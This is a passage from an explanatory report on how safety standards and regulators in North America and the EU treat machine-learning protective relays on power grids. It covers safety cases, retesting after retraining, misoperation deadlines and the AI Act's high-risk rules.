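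The report also grades how a system uses AI. A detector that trips a breaker would be at usage level A1, where AI can make a safety decision automatically. AI that only helps engineers design a relay is at level B, and AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is strictly separated from it is at level D. PNNL's preferred approach, using machine learning to find rules that engineers then read and install, is at level B. If the engineers can fully explain a rule, they may be able to treat it like ordinary software.

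For Class II systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards asks whether the test data include every dangerous situation that engineers have identified, whether they cover reasonable variations of each situation, whether they contain enough varied examples, and whether the model's answers stay stable when an input changes slightly. PROTECT-90 does not meet the first criterion for a general-purpose relay because it contains no transformer switching.

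#### Status in December 2026

The second edition of IEC 61508, whose software requirements are in IEC (2010), is still in force. Voting on the third edition's software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). Its draft scope, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also mentions the three technology classes and refers readers to the AI report. According to IEC, another part revises the guidance on "proven in use" evidence, which could affect how much credit a controller gets for years of successful operation.

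A more specific set of documents, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. The first part will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safeguards around AI, according to the project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part will give examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft in April 2026. BSI acknowledges that until these documents appear, the general safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI. For now, a utility that wants to use a learned relay has to assemble much of the safety argument itself.

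### A safety case for one learned relay

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, and extends it to controllers trained by trial and error. AMLAS puts particular emphasis on the surrounding system, because engineers can't clearly judge how dangerous an error rate is until they know what else could prevent or worsen the harm.

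A hypothetical rural feeder runs through dry grassland and serves 1,000 customers. Its conventional relay detects ordinary short circuits but often misses a fallen wire. The utility wants to add a learned detector that can trip the same breaker as the relay. The utility's main claim is that the detector will make people near the feeder safer. The evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
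|---|---|---|
| The detector can't stop the conventional relay from tripping | They have separate sensors, power supplies and trip circuits, and a crew tested the relay with the detector switched off | They share a breaker, which could stick |
| The detector causes fewer than one false trip every two years | One false trip in 12 relay-years of shadow operation, on this feeder and 11 similar ones | The other feeders may differ, and the summer was mild |
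| It detects at least 90 percent of fallen wires | Crews dropped a live wire 30 times, and the detector responded every time | All the tests took place on three days |
| The installed model is the one that passed the tests | A digital fingerprint of the software matches the test record | A supplier could change the sensor's own software |
| The utility will notice if the detector gets worse | Staff review its scores monthly and can disable it remotely | Some changes may not affect the scores |

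The second claim passes if results from all 12 feeders can be pooled, because one false trip in 12 relay-years gives an upper limit of 4.7/12, or about 0.4 a year. The false trip happened on one of the other 11 feeders, and this feeder's own year without one shows only that its rate is below three a year. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found that a model can raise many more false alarms at a new location, so engineers should check that the feeders are similar before pooling their results.

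The third claim has the weakest support. Thirty detections in 30 independent tests would put the upper limit on the share of wires missed at about 10 percent. But soil moisture strongly affects the current from a fallen wire, and it hardly changed during each day of testing. If moisture alone decided the outcome, the crews ran only three independent tests, and the limit would rise to 63 percent. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence is sound. The wire tests meet the first condition, but it is unclear whether they meet the second.

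An error here would do limited harm by itself, because the conventional relay would have missed the same wires. The harm would be greater if the utility trusted the detector enough to send fewer patrols or leave the line on in stronger winds. The safety case should therefore rule out such changes until crews have repeated the tests on wet, dry and frozen ground, which is fairly inexpensive.

PSRC's engineers favour this kind of arrangement, in which machine learning complements conventional protection. They argue against replacing a proven method, even one that occasionally fails, without clear justification. If the learned detector replaced the conventional relay on this feeder, a missed short circuit could start a fire or injure someone, and 30 wire tests would be far too few to justify the replacement.

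People who write safety cases usually want approval, so they can easily collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. An independent reviewer should look for conditions that would make each claim false. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on the independence of people who do such assurance work.

### When a change voids the evidence

Suppose a learned relay causes a false trip after 250 relay-years of testing. Engineers add the event to the training data and retrain the model, which then handles that event correctly. The new model has no operating record, and it may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The utility may never reach 300 relay-years if it restarts the count after every correction, but if it keeps the earlier total, it is relying on the record of a different controller.

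Stored recordings are a partial solution. One relay's three voltages and three currents, sampled 6,400 times a second at two bytes each, take up about 2.4 terabytes a year. A utility with 300 relay-years of complete recordings would have about 730 terabytes to run through each new model. The neural network in the August framework needed about 7 microseconds per decision. With a decision every 5 milliseconds, the full replay would take at least 160 days on one computer of the kind that ran that network, or less than two days on 100.

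Replaying the old model's recordings through the new model would quickly show whether the new one trips falsely in any situation that the old one experienced. Engineers can't count recordings used for retraining as evidence, because the model has already learned from them, so they should permanently set some aside for testing. Even these recordings gradually lose value if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the test.

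| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for the same model | Computing time and recorded scores | Error rates, which engineers can recalculate from the scores |
| Retrained model | Tests of wiring and breaker | Simulation, replay, hardware tests and some shadow operation |
| Same model at another relay | Computing time on the same hardware | Local simulation, commissioning and shadow operation |
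| New sensor or sampling rate | Test of the trip circuit | Commissioning, hardware tests and shadow operation |
| Smaller version of the model, or a new processor | Original recordings | Comparison of every decision with the old version, and timing |
| New line or large solar plant nearby | Tests of wiring and breaker | Simulation of the changed grid, then shadow operation |

Conventional relays also need new tests after a software update and new settings after a change to the grid, but engineers can often limit that work because they know which calculation has changed. Retraining a model might change any of its decisions, so the safe assumption is that none of the earlier evidence about those decisions still applies.

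A controller that keeps learning in service would need new evidence after every update. The AI report's example classification allows learning during operation only at usage level D, where the AI can't affect the safety function. A utility could let a separate copy learn in shadow operation and then submit it for approval as a new model.

### What should withdraw authority

A utility that approves 100 relays at a rate of 0.01 false trips per relay per year should expect about one false trip a year. If the approved rate were correct, the chance of four or more in a year would be only 2 percent, so a fourth is a reasonable point at which to withdraw the whole group's authority to trip equipment. If the true rate were ten times higher, the fourth false trip would come after about five months on average. The utility shouldn't wait for a fourth if the first two have the same cause, or if several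 relays trip at once.

Missed trips give a slower warning. If a detector's miss rate rises from 1 to 10 percent on a line with five faults a year, the first miss takes an average of two years to appear. Many methods for detecting drift need frequent feedback about errors, which a relay rarely gets, but the detector produces scores constantly, even when there are no faults. If those scores move gradually towards the trip threshold over several months, engineers should return the detector to shadow operation and investigate before it trips falsely.

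Faults are unusual, so a monitor that withdraws authority as soon as the measurements look unlike the training data could disable the detector just as a wire hits the ground. It would be better to base this decision on slower signs, such as a changed grid layout, a lost time signal or an hour of abnormal voltage. During a fault, only a clear failure such as missing data should disable the detector at once.

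The controller should automatically lose its authority to trip equipment in some cases, such as when its software version is unapproved, a review is overdue or the grid has changed in a way the safety case doesn't cover. It can keep running in shadow operation while engineers look for the cause. On the rural feeder, withdrawing the detector's authority would remove the only automatic protection against many fallen wires. The utility would need a plan for that, such as extra patrols or switching the line off on the most dangerous days.

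## Rules and approval for automated disconnection

A utility that has finished testing a learned relay may still need someone else's agreement before connecting it to a breaker. A hypothetical example is a relay on a high-voltage transmission line that uses a neural network to determine from local currents and voltages whether the line has a fault. The relay can open the breaker at its end of the line by itself, and a conventional relay stays connected beside it.

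In North America, the approval a protective device needs depends more on what it disconnects than on its use of a neural network. If it only protects its own line, the utility can approve it alone. If it also disconnects generators or customers elsewhere, the utility needs approval from its reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The European Union regulates the neural network itself, but the supplier will normally assess its own product.

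| | Learned relay, North America | Learned remedial action scheme, North America | Learned relay, EU from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees beforehand | The utility's own engineers | The reliability coordinator | The supplier certifies the relay and the utility decides whether to install it |
| What the company prepares | Nothing for outside approval | Drawings, conditions, actions and studies | Technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and a registration |
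| After a false trip | The utility has 120 days to identify the misoperation | The utility has 120 days to analyse what happened | The supplier reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

### An ordinary relay in North America

NERC writes and enforces the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, reports more than 100 standards and over 1,800 registered companies. The standards don't cover local distribution, so state regulators would oversee the fallen-wire detector on the rural feeder. Canadian provinces set their own dates for standards to take effect. British Columbia, for example, made the current misoperation standard mandatory on 29 October 2022, according to the NERC text for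 the province, about 19 months after it took effect in the United States.

No NERC standard deals specifically with learned models. The general standards still apply, including the rule on heavily loaded lines, which was adopted after the 2003 blackout. Testing is the only way engineers could show that a learned relay complies with that rule, and the standard doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

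In 2024, NERC was fairly optimistic about AI in protection. It suggested that AI could adapt protection settings without people having to change them, and that less experienced operators could then do the work of senior ones. NERC described its views on AI in grid operations as preliminary, and they don't authorize anything.

### When the relay becomes a remedial action scheme

Suppose the utility also sets the device to disconnect a wind farm 60 kilometres away if the line opens while carrying a lot of power, to keep the remaining lines within their limits. This makes the device a remedial action scheme, so the standard PRC-012-2 applies. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved PRC-012-2, which is still the current version.

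NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires a utility to send the reliability coordinator several documents before a scheme enters service. These are drawings, descriptions of the conditions the scheme is meant to remedy and the actions it will take, and a summary of any technical studies. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review them, unless the two agree on another schedule. The utility must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator finds before it gets approval.

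The description of a conventional scheme can be a table like the one in the three-line example. If the scheme uses a learned controller, the utility can describe the simulated events used in training, but not exactly where the controller switches from doing nothing to disconnecting the wind farm. The standard doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a learned controller, though the coordinator may request additional information on any aspect of the scheme. A careful coordinator could therefore ask for a year of shadow operation, while another might accept a summary of simulations.

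#### A limit on the harm from one error

At least every five years, the planning coordinator, which studies the future needs of the grid, has to evaluate each scheme. One of its questions is what would happen if a single component malfunctioned and the scheme operated when it should not. The grid must remain stable, without a cascade, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. (Schemes that could never contribute to a cascade or instability get a simpler evaluation.)

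This is probably the most useful existing rule for learned controllers, because it doesn't depend on how often the controller is wrong. If the grid can lose the wind farm's 400 megawatts without trouble, the scheme passes regardless of how the controller makes its decisions. A scheme that could wrongly disconnect 3,000 megawatts might fail even if its developers expected only one false trip in a thousand years.

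The rule was not written with neural networks in mind, and it is unclear whether a wrong decision by a network running on healthy hardware counts as a component malfunction. The evaluation also covers one malfunction in one scheme. If ten schemes use the same neural network, each could pass its own evaluation and all ten could still make the same mistake during one storm. The planning coordinator must check for adverse interactions between schemes, but the requirement doesn't mention shared software.

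#### Retraining and repeated review

A utility needs a new review when it changes a scheme's logic, unless it is only correcting existing errors. This exception is reasonable for a conventional scheme. For example, a utility should not need a four-month review to correct a value that an engineer entered as 400 instead of 4,000.

Suppose the learned controller wrongly disconnects the wind farm, and engineers retrain it until it handles that event correctly. They could argue that the exception applies because they corrected an error, but retraining may also have changed other decisions, which the review is supposed to examine. The safer reading is that every retrained network needs a new review. At four months each, three updates a year would keep the controller under review all year, so utilities would have a strong reason to retrain less often and test more thoroughly.

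The standard also requires a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve for schemes with limited impact. For a learned controller, the test would mainly check the wiring and breakers.

### The months after a false trip

If the imagined relay only protects its own line, a false trip falls under a different standard, NERC's PRC-004-6, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*. The owner has 120 days from the trip to determine whether its protection misoperated. After finding a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan or explain why no action is possible or worthwhile. The standard took effect in the United States on 1 April 2021 and excludes remedial action schemes, whose deadlines are in PRC-012-2.

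Suppose a false trip happens on 1 March 2028, and the utility uses all the time it has:

| | Ordinary relay | Remedial action scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Identify or analyse the error | 29 June | 29 June |
| Write a corrective plan | 28 August, if engineers find the cause on 29 June | 31 December, if the utility reports a deficiency on 29 June |
| Complete the correction | On the date in the utility's own plan | On the date in the utility's own plan |

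Neither standard requires the owner to switch the device off in the meantime. That is tolerable for a conventional relay with a wrong setting, which usually endangers one line. But if the utility has installed the same neural network at 40 substations, all 40 copies could keep running for most of a year. PRC-004-6 requires the owner to evaluate whether the corrective plan applies to its other protection systems, including those at other locations. That evaluation may be the most important part of the plan for a learned relay, but it has the same 60-day deadline.

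The standard has a larger gap if engineers can't explain the false trip. The 60-day deadline for a plan starts when the owner first identifies a cause. With a neural network, engineers may reproduce the error and still not know what in the waveform triggered it. A utility could reasonably record the cause as "the network misclassified a switching operation", and the deadline would apply. But if it recorded the cause as unknown, it would have no deadline. Earlier versions required owners to keep investigating until they found a cause or declared that they could not. NERC retired that requirement in a review meant to make its standards more efficient.

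PRC-012-2 raises a similar problem, because the utility must determine whether the scheme "responded as designed". Nobody designed a learned controller's response to each event. If the controller trips unnecessarily, the utility could answer yes because the software ran correctly, or no because the trip wasn't needed. The utility must also determine whether events on the grid appropriately triggered the scheme, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused any harm, and these questions suit a learned controller better.

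### What American regulators did in 2026

NERC and FERC's AI-related actions in 2026 mostly concern the electricity that AI uses. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file, by 31 December, standards for computational loads, meaning sites such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These standards could help prevent another sudden loss of load like the one in Virginia, but they don't cover neural networks that open breakers.

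They do suggest how quickly a standard for learned controllers could arrive if FERC ordered one. NERC filed its proposal about four months after the order, although it had already been working on the problem. PRC-012-2 took longer, with FERC approving it 16 months after NERC's board adopted it in May 2016. NERC is also trying to speed up the whole process. In February 2026, its board accepted reforms that include choosing priorities for new standards twice a year, according to Mitchell in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*.

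In a closer precedent, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards in March 2026 so that utilities could adopt virtualization, in which several separate systems run as software on shared hardware. Regulators adapted existing standards to the new technology without creating a separate licence for it.

### Does the European AI Act cover the relay?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's definition of an AI system covers the imagined relay, because its network inferred its rule from data, but not an ordinary relay, which follows only rules that people wrote.

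The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions for critical infrastructure, all of which must hold. The system must be a safety component, it must be used in the management and operation of a listed service such as electricity supply, and a national government must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity".

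#### Safety component

The relay meets the first condition fairly clearly. The draft guidelines list six safety functions, and disconnecting a short circuit performs at least two of them. It prevents physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure, and it limits harm that has begun.

The EU changed the legal definition while the guidelines were still a draft. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The supplier determines that purpose, according to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). The amended Act exempts systems used only to improve performance or convenience without any bearing on safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier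 might seek this exemption by marketing the relay as a way to reduce unnecessary outages, but a relay that misses a fault can leave a broken wire live.

The draft's gas pipeline example gives the supplier only weak support for arguing that a conventional relay beside the learned one keeps the learned relay out of the high-risk category. In that example, an AI tool that predicts maintenance needs is not high-risk where existing safety systems remain independently operational. That tool only makes predictions, while the learned relay opens a breaker. A conventional relay beside it can make up for a missed trip, but not for a false one.

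#### The electricity examples

None of McCann FitzGerald's electricity examples is a protective relay. Its high-risk examples are AI that guards the perimeter of electrical sites and AI that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures. It lists cybersecurity monitoring as outside the high-risk category, along with demand forecasting to optimise the grid where other systems handle the core safety functions.

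The imagined relay most resembles the anomaly detector, but it also acts on what it detects. If monitoring shutdown procedures is high-risk, carrying out a shutdown should be too. The European Commission does not consider its examples exhaustive.

The category could also include tools that leave the decision to a person. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that under the draft, human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk. If a European utility used PG&E's method for predicting where power lines will start fires, the model might qualify because it detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm, even though an officer makes the final decision. A tool such as GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve congestion, could more plausibly be classed as mere optimisation.

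#### A designated critical entity

The third condition depends on the buyer. A national transmission company will very probably qualify, since under an EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, governments designate transmission operators whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. A factory that owns a short high-voltage line may not qualify. If it doesn't, the same relay would be high-risk at the transmission company but outside this category at the factory, although a missed fault could kill a worker at either.

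The supplier may not know whether its buyer is a critical entity, because the draft does not require the buyer to say so. The buyer can instead use its purchase documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. A supplier that wants to sell to transmission companies would do best to meet those rules from the start.

#### A draft without binding force

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could therefore reject the critical-entity condition or read it differently. The public consultation ran until 23 June 2026, and the Commission's page still presents the text as a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for adopting a final version. The draft also came out before the new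 definition of a safety component became law, so its wording may have to change.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for electricity were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that supervise them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

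Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still make their exempt systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore run the imagined relay for many years without meeting the rules if it installed it in November 2027, but would have to comply from the first day if it installed it in January 2028.

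The exemption also gives owners a reason not to improve an old relay. If retraining the network counts as a significant change in design, an owner who corrects a dangerous error brings the relay under the high-risk rules, which the owner could avoid by leaving the error alone. Stating clearly that safety corrections don't end the exemption would remove this incentive, but it would also let owners change the network without any of the checks that the Act requires.

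### What the supplier and the utility must do

The AI Act's duties are general, and the supplier has to translate them into protection engineering:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The supplier identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and tests the system throughout its life | Separate limits for false and missed trips, and tests with transformer switching as well as faults |
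| Logging | The system records relevant events automatically, and the supplier and user keep the logs they control for at least six months | The measurements, score and model version behind each trip |
| Accuracy | The system performs at an appropriate level, and the instructions state that level | Both error rates, with the number of tests behind them |
| Human oversight | People can monitor the system, understand its limits and override or stop it | A way to block the relay's trip order and return to conventional protection |

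The Act sets no numerical limit on errors. A relay with one false trip a year could comply if the supplier disclosed the rate and could defend it as appropriate. Six months of logs is rather short for a device that may face a real fault only a few times a year. Human oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, so it doesn't have to include approving each trip, which would be impossible for this relay.

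For AI in electricity supply, the supplier checks its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the product with a national authority. No outside body has to test the relay first, although the authorities can investigate it later and order the supplier to withdraw it. Under the amending regulation, a relay that meets the conditions of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

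A utility that retrains the network on data from its own lines takes over the supplier's duties if the change is substantial, which broadly means that the original assessment did not foresee it and that it affects compliance. Under the amended Act, the first supplier must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give the utility access for testing. The failure modes would be especially useful, because the utility can't otherwise learn what went wrong at the supplier's other customers. A supplier that expects local retraining could avoid the transfer of duties by including the retraining in the original assessment.

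The supplier must report a false trip to the authorities only if it was a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and for such disruptions. If the neighbouring lines pick up the power and no customer notices, the trip isn't a serious incident. Even a regional blackout that ends after ten hours may not be irreversible, although it would probably cause some other harm that counts. The supplier must still monitor how its product performs, but the NERC standards are better at revealing small errors because they classify every false trip on the transmission grid as a misoperation.

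### Guidance and rules elsewhere

CISA and its partner agencies state that their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment is voluntary, and that it neither imposes requirements nor overrides existing ones. A utility can ignore it without breaking any rule, but after a blackout investigators might ask why the utility didn't follow it.

The agencies advise against using large language models for safety decisions, partly because these models tend to produce plausible but false answers. They write "AI such as LLMs", so it's not entirely clear whether the advice extends to other models. The imagined relay's network produces only a score, so it can't invent an explanation. But in the same passage the agencies warn more generally that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that applies to the relay.

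Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed the guidance, which is also voluntary in Britain. The binding British rules on protection concern performance. For example, the Grid Code normally requires main protection to clear faults on the 400-kilovolt grid within 80 milliseconds, whatever type of relay trips the breaker.

China's mandatory national code on grid stability similarly specifies what the grid must withstand. After a common single fault, the grid must stay stable and keep supplying customers. After a rarer, more severe fault, it must stay stable but may shed some load. In the worst cases, the protection must try to prevent a collapse. Either a learned or a conventional controller could help a grid meet any of these requirements or cause it to fail them.

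### Do learned controllers need approval of their own?

The case for relying on existing rules is that customers lose the same power whether a neural network or a wrong setting caused the trip. Conventional relays enter service without outside approval, even though they sometimes misoperate. If a learned relay did better, an extra approval step would only keep the worse conventional relay in service longer. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as learned, because the arming formula at Jim Bridger and the Colombian utility's optimised settings both came partly from simulations, but engineers can read them.

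These are good arguments for judging performance, but the existing rules also assume that a utility can describe the conditions under which a device will act, find the cause of an error and correct one part of the logic without disturbing the rest. A neural network fits none of these assumptions well. Performance can also take hundreds of relay-years to measure, and if 40 relays share a flaw that appears only in an emergency, the first misoperation reports could come after 40 lines are lost on the same afternoon.

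Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* argues that a supplier's update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without entering the utility's change process under CIP-010, NERC's standard on changes to important computer systems. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that advises utilities on such matters, so it has an interest in the problem, but the concern is plausible for tools that run on a supplier's servers. It is less serious for the imagined relay, because a new network would normally arrive as a new software version, which the utility would have to record. However, the checks that CIP-010 then requires concern cybersecurity, so an update could pass them all and still double the rate of false trips.

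The European law shows that separate rules for AI aren't necessarily stricter. It requires more documentation than NERC does, but it sets no error rate and lets suppliers assess themselves. If the draft guidelines are adopted, it also won't cover companies that no government has designated. None of its requirements is as concrete as the one in PRC-012-2 that the grid stay stable when a scheme operates by mistake.

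Most of the gaps in the American rules look small enough to close by amendment, as FERC did for virtualization. NERC could state that retraining always counts as a change in logic. It could also set a deadline for corrective plans even when the owner can't explain an error, and require utilities to record which version of the neural network runs at each location. A learned remedial action scheme would then face a reasonable review before it entered service and after each change.

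Ordinary relays are harder to regulate because no outside body reviews them in advance. Requiring approval for every learned relay would be excessive, since the N-1 margin normally covers one false trip. But the margin doesn't cover 40 lines that trip together because their relays use the same model. Regulators could therefore base the approval requirement on how much equipment a single version of the model can disconnect. A utility could try the relay on one line under its own authority, but would need the reliability coordinator's approval before installing it on so many lines that losing them all at once would endanger the grid.
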